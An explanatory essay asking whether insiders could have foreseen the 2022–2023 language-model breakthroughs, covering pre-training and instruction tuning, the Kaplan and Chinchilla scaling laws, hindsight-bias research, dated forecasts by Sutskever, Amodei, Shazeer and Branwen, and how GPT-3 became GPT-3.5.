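# Were the generative AI breakthroughs of 2022 to 2023 foreseeable to people working inside the field?

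## What happened in 2022 and 2023, and what would it mean to have foreseen it?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At the start of 2022 they were mostly a tool for software developers and researchers, who had to word their requests carefully to get useful results. By March 2023 they were widely used by the public, and OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a stronger model, GPT-4. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-4* (2023) reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated American bar exam, where the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023 that press coverage of ChatGPT used words like "breathtaking" and "astounding". It is harder to find out whether the people who built these systems were as astonished, because they had seen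 results that nobody else had, and many of them described their expectations only after the outcome was known.

### How a language model is made

Developers usually train a GPT model in two stages. The first, and by far the larger, is pre-training. The developers collect a huge body of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model may pick up some arithmetic and French because they help it predict text that contains them, although nobody sets out to teach it either subject at this stage.

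Developers track pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69; at one tenth it is about 2.3. These losses are averaged over many tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, commonly estimated as six per parameter per token of training text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which by that estimate took about 3 × 10²³ operations. They also trained seven smaller models and found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose.

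A model that has only been pre-trained continues the user's text, which may not answer the request. Jan Leike of OpenAI gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a pattern on a web page.

The second stage, instruction tuning, deals with this problem. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and tuned GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers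 trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pre-training, and OpenAI thought it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after RLHF. So most of the ability comes from pre-training and much of the usability from tuning. A forecaster who watched only the loss could have predicted the ability and missed the usability entirely.

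Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from elementary school to professional licensing exams. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. When the benchmark came out, GPT-3 scored 44%, while most other models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

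*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The model has to write out the final answer, which counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, so guessing gains almost nothing. The best model of early 2021 got about 7%, while computer science undergraduates got between 40% and 90%. HumanEval, the third benchmark that matters for this period, consists of short Python programming tasks. The score is the share of tasks for which the model's code passes a set of tests.

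### The releases, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. Developers could call it from their own programs through OpenAI's API. OpenAI added an early version of InstructGPT, the tuned model that Ouyang and colleagues described, to the API in January 2021 and made the InstructGPT models the default on 27 January 2022.

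Around that time OpenAI finished training a model in a new series, GPT-3.5, on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The company later called GPT-3.5 a "test run" of the rebuilt training system it then used for GPT-4. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture, also boomed that year.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". It was a GPT-3.5 model tuned further for conversation. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same method as for InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently, with human trainers writing whole dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. AIwire (2022) reported that the company had not previously announced GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, after six months of further tuning and testing.

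Some people inside OpenAI had GPT-3.5 for most of a year before the public heard its name, and GPT-4 existed in the laboratory three months before ChatGPT came out. An employee who spoke confidently in late 2022 about what the next model would do may have been describing a model they had already seen. For staff with access, a prediction about GPT-4 counts as foresight only if it dates from before August 2022, and preferably from before the training run began. For everyone else, the cut-off is GPT-4's release.

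### What there was to foresee, and who could have foreseen it

The easiest prediction was that the next model, trained with more compute, would have a lower loss and better average scores. Someone could predict this correctly with little idea of what the improvement would be useful for.

Predicting particular abilities, and when they would arrive, is much harder than predicting general improvement. OpenAI's published exam results show how uneven the gains were from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On the Advanced Placement calculus exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, the score rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. In the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, it rose from about the 32nd percentile to the 99th. The Advanced Placement English literature score stayed at 2 out of 5, and the score on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for younger high-school students, fell slightly, from 36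 to 30 out of 150. Someone confident that GPT-4 would be better could not have worked out from that alone which of these scores would change. A prediction also needs a date, because a prediction that machines will one day pass the bar exam is almost certain to come true.

Foreseeing the public reception is a separate matter. The tuning method behind ChatGPT had been in OpenAI's API for more than a year, yet the chatbot drew a million users in five days (Willison, 2025). That outcome depended on price, the chat format and what people wanted, and knowing how to train a language model gives no special insight into those.

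Four groups of people might have foreseen some of this. The first is insiders, people at a frontier lab with access to unreleased models or results. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Access is what counts here, and some people had it without being employees. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4 before its release, and more than 50 took part.

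Researchers outside the labs understood the methods and could read the published papers and use the released models, but they could not see unreleased results. Even when OpenAI launched GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training compute. Skilled forecasters include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. They usually know less about AI than researchers do but have practice in turning scattered evidence into probabilities. The public had little evidence beyond products and news reports.

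Comparing these groups helps explain why a result surprised people. If insiders expected it but outside researchers did not, the outsiders probably lacked private information. If both groups were surprised, better access would not have been enough to predict it.

### Hindsight, and how to rank the evidence

Hindsight bias can distort insiders' answers when they are asked what they expected, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before the event.

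In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war was obscure enough that the students were unlikely to know the result. He randomly divided them into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four received a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the passage. The table gives the average estimates for one set of 100 students, 20 to a group.

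| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the design with other events and other students, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all of them, students who had heard an ending thought it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a research paper from 2020 could seem more important to someone who has since used GPT-4.

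In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The inflation shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. Another study he describes most resembles the situation of an AI researcher in an interview. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

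Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. The replication record in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, from the open-science organisation FORRT, lists one success and two failures for the 1975 paper. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. The other failure, from 2024, is reported in almost the same words and may draw on the same participants. The size of the effect in this design is therefore uncertain. The wider evidence for the bias does not depend on this design, because the 2012 review counted more than 800 papers featuring the bias, covering medical diagnosis and labour disputes as well as invented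 exercises. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so an honest insider who knows about it can still misremember.

For this reason the date of a piece of evidence matters more than the seniority of the person who supplies it. Registered forecasts, which are written down and dated before the outcome is known, deserve the most trust because they fix the claim and the probability, so people cannot improve them from memory afterwards. AI researchers rarely make them, as Planned Obsolescence pointed out. A forecast that a company registers internally and publishes together with the result, as OpenAI did for part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, is weaker evidence because outsiders cannot tell whether other forecasts went unpublished.

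The next kind of evidence is money and effort committed beforehand. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, which is hard to explain unless OpenAI's leaders took the prospect of better models seriously. But they need not have been confident, since even a one-in-ten chance of a large enough reward would justify the expense. Spending on a general-purpose model is also very weak evidence of which exams anyone expected it to pass.

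Papers, emails and launch announcements from the time rank below that. The people writing them did not yet know the outcome, but they had audiences in mind. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced ChatGPT as "an early demo of what's possible", he may have been stating a modest expectation or protecting the company from complaints about a flawed product.

Interviews given years later are the weakest evidence. Hindsight bias tends to make people remember having expected what happened, so an insider who admits to surprise is somewhat more believable than one who claims foresight. But admissions of surprise also call for some caution, because a company can profit from the story that its product amazed the people who made it.

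## Who bet on larger models before 2022, and on what evidence?

By mid-2020, the best evidence for building much larger language models was a set of graphs showing that loss fell along a smooth line as researchers added compute, parameters or text. Developers could use the formula for such a line, called a scaling law, to estimate a model's loss before training it. Some people had bet on scale before these graphs existed, on weaker evidence.

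### Fitting a scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, produced the best-known of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many Transformers, the kind of neural network behind the GPT models, and measured each one's loss. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and varied in shape, from many narrow layers to a few wide ones. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.

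Changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few per cent. Model size, the amount of training text and compute had much larger effects, which followed a regular pattern. Doubling the parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5% as long as the model had enough text to learn from.

To find the law for compute, the researchers identified the lowest loss that any model reached with each amount of compute. They plotted these losses against compute on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. The points lay close to a straight line over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. A straight line on such axes represents a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Anyone who trusts the line can extend it to predict the loss of a larger model.

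The general form of the law is

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. The number a sets the height of the curve and depends on the units and on how the developers cut text into tokens. The exponent b is negative and sets how quickly the loss falls. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. It exists because text is partly unpredictable: even a perfect reader cannot know what a novelist will call the next character. The remaining part, aCᵇ, is the reducible loss.

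Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because it includes a constant that more compute doesn't reduce. If the reducible loss is 1.0 and the constant is 1.7, ten times the compute lowers the total from 2.70 to about 2.59, a fall of 4%. The gains are dependable but require large increases in compute, and the formula doesn't measure how much more useful a 4% lower loss makes a model.

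The published fit left out the constant c. The researchers knew that a pure power law could not hold forever, since it eventually predicts a loss close to zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data. They also found that their equations contradicted each other at larger scales, where the loss predicted from compute fell below what the amount of training text would allow. They put the crossing point at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten or so, and expected the law to fail there or earlier. GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Anyone betting on models much larger than GPT-3 was therefore betting on scales beyond the point where the researchers expected the law to fail. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the law, which made it hard to know when to trust it.

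### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and training tokens, but their advice was wrong. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Other developers did much the same. By early 2022 the largest models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, yet most had trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

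Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Very small models were too small to benefit fully from all the text, and very large ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough of it. Loss was lowest at a size in between, and the researchers tracked how that size grew with the budget.

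Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high. The loss was therefore higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. This made training on less text look less effective than it is, which distorted the trade-off between size and text. Kaplan and colleagues also used much smaller models. Many had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million.

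Hoffmann and colleagues also put the missing constant into their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. If the developer splits the compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, both penalties shrink as the same power of compute. The formula then reduces to aCᵇ + c, where b = −αβ/(α + β) and c = E. OpenAI used a curve of this kind, including the constant, to predict GPT-4's loss.

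To test the new advice, the researchers trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but they trained it on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

The correction has mostly held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published values for the formula above fitted it badly. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have since reproduced the main result of about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers who care about the cost of running a model use far more tokens per parameter. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, for example, used about 1,875.

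The enthusiasts of 2020 were right that larger models would perform better, but wrong about how to train them. Some of the progress in 2022 came from correcting that mistake, which required no additional compute. They could not have forecast that gain because they did not know about the mistake.

### From a lower loss to useful abilities

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that someone still had to check whether a lower loss made models more useful on real language tasks. They also compared their smooth curves to a curve of economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies produced the growth.

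GPT-3 was the first big test of scaling. Its loss landed close to the predicted trend, and from a few examples it could learn to do some arithmetic, anagrams and analogy questions from an American college entrance exam. But its scores on standard benchmarks rose only moderately, and many researchers were unimpressed. The independent writer Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, that the consensus at first was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. He adds that half a year later, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along.

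*The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) gave the fullest early argument for why a lower loss should bring new abilities. Branwen measures loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A model that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers this to around 5, and learning to spell whole words lowers it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences start to make sense by about 2 bits, while people reach about 0.7.

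Once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining errors involve things like facts, cause and effect, and keeping track of who is alive in a story. Each kind of error affects few characters of text. Branwen estimates that always picking the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, rather than guessing between "he" and "she", improves a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, a tiny improvement in loss can reflect an ability that people care about a great deal.

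The argument gives a reason to expect new abilities but no way to tell which ones will come or when. Branwen calculated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote that he did not know what such a model would be able to do and knew of nobody who did. In a comment under *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he pointed out that scores on actual tasks fluctuate far more than the loss does. Because the scaling laws for loss do not give benchmark scores, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected those scores directly from the results for the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper.

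Branwen also overstated GPT-3's improvement when he wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits and the second is in nats, the natural-logarithm units that Kaplan and colleagues used. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was about 25%. The worked example above also suggests that the loss didn't halve, since that would have taken about a million times the compute. If anything, the corrected figure helps his case, because a smaller drop in loss had produced the same new abilities.

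### The early believers

The best dated evidence comes from the emails of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published some of them during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and they show that Sutskever changed his mind. In February 2016 he told Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas." He thought large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people.

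By June 2017 he was writing that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". His reasons were that engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 improved whenever the team added computing power. A month later he argued that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000.

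In these emails, Sutskever bet on self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, rather than on language models. He called self-play a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He expected to find the right algorithm by experimenting in simulated worlds full of competing programs. He predicted "convincing chatbots" within three years, but didn't mention training them on huge amounts of text. The emails are therefore poor evidence that he foresaw GPT-3, though they are good evidence that he foresaw the importance of compute.

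OpenAI similarly says that its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. The company wrote this account much later, during the same dispute, but the emails support its main point.

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, says he reached a similar view at about the same time. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he dates a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" to 2017. It lists factors including raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, and the length of training. He says the document was not specifically about language models.

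The date is a little uncertain, because Amodei also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He was describing the document from memory almost a decade later, though an error of a year would not change much. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues is firmer evidence, since Amodei is one of its authors and guided the project. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. The paper is dated January 2020, which supports that claim.

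At Google, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, compared language models of different sizes. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) showed slides of the results, which he dates to 2018. He had trained the models on Wikipedia without its article on Abraham Lincoln, then had them write one. The article from a model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as an "American voodoo activist". The article from a model with 5 billion parameters described him as a lawyer and president who took office in March 1861 and was assassinated in April 1865, but wrongly gave his birthplace as New Jersey.

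Shazeer then worked out what a much bigger model would need. Training 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹¹ tokens in a week takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, far more than one machine could do. His next slide read "So build a supercomputer". GPT-3 came out two years later with 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, close to his figures. The slides don't give a year for such a model or list what it would do. Shazeer followed these old slides with one that read "I Told You So", and he chose which ones to show after he knew how things had turned out.

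People often credit Shazeer with another prediction. Around 2020 he is said to have written an internal memo about Google's chatbot Meena, forecasting that language models would become part of everyday life. Google has not published the memo, so outsiders cannot check its wording, its date or whether it said how soon this would happen. This makes it much weaker evidence than the slides.

Unlike the others in this group, Branwen had no inside access, and he does not claim to have foreseen GPT-3. He writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he was highly sceptical when he first took an interest in AI. Even in 2020, he thought the curves were starting to bend and expected that going past about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. After GPT-3 changed his mind, he predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, at a cost of perhaps $10 million to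 $100 million each. He guessed that models would beat many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, but did not specify a year. Bibliographies date the essay to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but Branwen has added to it since.

### What the doubters had on their side

The sceptics had better arguments than their later reputation suggests, and Branwen listed several himself. Learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists. A model might have used all its capacity to memorise facts and surface patterns, since that lowers the loss fastest. Or the Transformer might have had a basic flaw that more compute could not fix. The existing curves could not rule out any of these problems, because they came from models too small to run into them.

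The sharpest doubt came from a blogger who accepted the scaling laws but questioned how much they mattered. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was the newest GPT model, the blogger predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would more reliably produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would stay weaker at it than at their other skills, and "little will come of it". This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, since nobody had shown that a given drop in loss leads to a given gain in reasoning, but GPT-4's exam results count heavily against the prediction.

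According to Branwen, DeepMind instead thought AGI would require researchers to invent the right algorithms one at a time, often using ideas from neuroscience, and that each could then be scaled up. Its Go program had beaten the world's best players, so the company had little reason to think this approach was failing.

Branwen points out that OpenAI had far less money and far fewer staff than DeepMind, and could never have won by copying it. Betting on scale made sense for OpenAI even if the odds were poor, because the safer strategy would probably have left it in second place. The decision to build GPT-3 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's leaders were confident scaling would work.

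### Counting the misses

Predictions tend to become famous only after they come true. Suppose ten research groups in 2015 had each bet on a different route to AI, and one route had worked. The group that chose it would have old emails predicting success, even if all ten had chosen at random. In 2010 nobody had a way of telling whose predictions would turn out to be right. Branwen overlooks this when he writes in his essay that the past decade was "easily predicted" if you listened to the right people.

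A fairer test is to check all the other predictions made by the people who turned out to be right. Only Sutskever and Branwen left enough dated forecasts to do this. The table shows a selection of their forecasts, weighted towards those clear enough to check.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, June 2017: OpenAI's program will solve one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | It beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
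| Sutskever, June 2017: a robot hand will solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls | December 2017 | OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019 |
| Sutskever, July 2017: OpenAI will "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model | End of August 2017 | Researchers were still working on the problem in 2022 |
| Sutskever, July 2017: robotics will be "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong |
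| Sutskever, July 2017: AI will consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Years late |
| Sutskever, July 2017: there will be convincing chatbots, though none should pass the Turing test | July 2020 | Depends on what counts as convincing |
| Branwen, 2020: GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | None | Wrong |
| Branwen, May 2022: the big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | May 2024 | Wrong |

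Nearly all of Sutskever's wrong predictions were too early, some by years. He was most overconfident about robots, where OpenAI had nothing like a scaling law to guide it. In the same email he expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least ten-thousand-fold that no chip came close to. He was also writing to a major donor, which may have encouraged him to promise a lot. Someone who always expects rapid progress will make some impressively accurate predictions if progress turns out to be rapid.

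Branwen's two errors in the table were in the opposite direction, because he underestimated how quickly other companies would follow OpenAI. He later called the 2022 forecast about big companies his "most important wrong prediction". In 2020 he had written that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did. By May 2022 he was listing their large models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

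Branwen did better on technical matters than on what companies would do, where he made his worst errors. In May 2022 he expected developers to stop adding parameters and to train models of PaLM's size on more text, which was the lesson of Chinchilla. He also expected video to be the next kind of content that AI would learn to generate. His main technical successes extended trends that researchers had already measured. He marked many of these forecasts himself, and did so candidly, but an independent judge might have been stricter about the vague ones.

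The scaling law is the evidence that the selection problem weakens least. Kaplan and colleagues published it before GPT-3 came out, with an exponent that anyone could check, and GPT-3's loss could easily have been higher than the law predicted. Hoffmann and colleagues later found the same kind of regularity at a rival company, though they overturned the earlier advice on how to allocate compute. No early believer had comparable evidence for when a model would pass an exam or hold a good conversation. Branwen answered "Not that I know of" when asked whether anyone had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the size they did.

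## Was GPT-3.5 a jump in ability to the people who trained it?

GPT-3.5 scored far higher than GPT-3, but OpenAI reached those scores through a series of changes over about two years. Its staff could use each version as soon as it was ready, and outside developers could try most of them, often within months. The improvement looked gradual to people who followed the whole series, but like a single jump to people who tried GPT-3 in 2020 and then nothing newer until ChatGPT in December 2022.

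### How GPT-3 became GPT-3.5

*How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), published eleven days after ChatGPT's launch, reconstructs the sequence of OpenAI's models from the company's documentation, published papers and outside tests. Yao Fu, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote it with colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, which had no access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

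By their account, OpenAI first improved GPT-3 in two directions. It tuned one version to follow instructions, and developers got an early form in January 2021. It trained another, with 12 billion parameters, on code and published it as Codex in July 2021. The instruction-tuned models handled ordinary text well but were weak at reasoning, while the early Codex could reason but was poor at ordinary text. OpenAI then combined the two approaches in code-davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model, which it trained on both text and code.

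The remaining steps were all tuning. OpenAI turned code-davinci-002 into text-davinci-002 by training it on example answers and on outputs that people had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, it used full reinforcement learning from human ratings (VentureBeat, 2022). It trained ChatGPT similarly, on dialogues. Fu and colleagues thought the dialogue training made the model better at keeping track of a conversation but removed nearly all its ability to learn a task from examples in the input.

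Fu and colleagues credited training on code with GPT-3.5's most surprising gain, its large improvement over GPT-3 at chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They wrote that the original GPT-3, which was not trained on code, could not reason this way, and that text-davinci-001, a tuned version of it, did so badly. Google's PaLM, which had some code in its training data, could do it. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) later found that code in pre-training helped on some tasks but could hurt on purely linguistic ones and on those that need factual knowledge. If code did improve GPT-3.5's reasoning, OpenAI may have gained the ability partly by accident, since it had trained Codex to write programs.

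Fu and colleagues also suspected that GPT-3.5 was a newly trained model rather than the original GPT-3 with extra training. Its training data ran into 2021, and it could take in at least twice as much text at once as GPT-3. OpenAI later described GPT-3.5 as a test run of its rebuilt training system, which fits their suspicion.

*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retested OpenAI's older models under the same conditions, shortly before the company withdrew them. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, which the models answered from memory after seeing one example.

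| Model | How OpenAI made it | When developers got it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3, with pre-training only | 2020 | 17.8% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 tuned on example answers | January 2021 | 7.1% |
| text-davinci-001 | A later instruction-tuned GPT-3 | January 2022 | 23.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | The first GPT-3.5 model, trained on text and code | March 2022 | 29.2% |
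| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 tuned on example answers and highly rated outputs | March 2022 | 28.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 tuned by reinforcement learning from ratings | November 2022 | 38.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | GPT-3.5 tuned for chat | March 2023 | 39.6% |

The score more than doubled, but no single step accounts for most of the rise. The scores also reflect both what a model knows and how well it answers. The first tuned model scored much lower than the GPT-3 it came from, though it had probably not forgotten that many facts. The ten-point rise from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 may also come more from better answering than from new knowledge, because tuning uses so little data.

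The change on MMLU was just as large. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 in March 2023, which raised the margin over guessing from 19 points to 45. On HumanEval, which OpenAI created after GPT-3 came out, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the programming tasks, compared with 26.2% for PaLM, a much larger model.

GPT-3.5's MMLU score was similar to those other companies were publishing. Chinchilla had scored within three points of it, and two of Google's 2022 models, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, reached 70.7% and 75.2%. Researchers who read those papers knew that scores around 70% were possible, even if they had never used a GPT-3.5 model.

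### What people preferred

Benchmark scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. In its InstructGPT experiment, OpenAI measured this more directly by asking people which answers they preferred.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their requests from developers who had tried an early tuned model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The first training step used about 13,000 requests with example answers. The second used 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each. The last step used 31,000 requests and no new human judgements. The researchers tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

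OpenAI tested the models on requests from customers whose data it had kept out of training. To put all the models on one scale, it compared each with the same 175-billion-parameter model, which had gone through only the first step of tuning. On this scale, the smallest tuned model beat the original GPT-3.

Contractors comparing the two largest models preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. The researchers also tested the original GPT-3 with worked examples in front of each request, using text that two of them had each spent an hour looking for. The contractors then preferred the tuned model 71% of the time. A skilled user could therefore get some of the benefit of tuning by writing such text, and few people had more practice at this than OpenAI's own staff.

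The main objection to the experiment is that the same contractors helped train the model and then judged it, so the model may simply have learned their tastes. The researchers checked this with a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. The requests might also have favoured InstructGPT, since people had written them for an earlier version of it, but requests written for the original GPT-3 gave similar results.

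Some of the examples show that GPT-3 often failed at tasks it could do. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it listed other stories to write, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 printed four multiple-choice options and did not pick one. On repeated attempts, however, it answered that question about half the time.

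The contractors' preference for the small tuned model doesn't show that it was more capable than GPT-3 in general. They were judging everyday requests, nearly half of which asked for a piece of writing, so their preferences are poor evidence about which model would answer more factual questions correctly or pass an exam. Benchmarks are an equally poor guide to what people like. The researchers tuned two more copies of GPT-3 on large collections of standard benchmark tasks with instructions, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these 78% and 79% of the time. Such collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark, like classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

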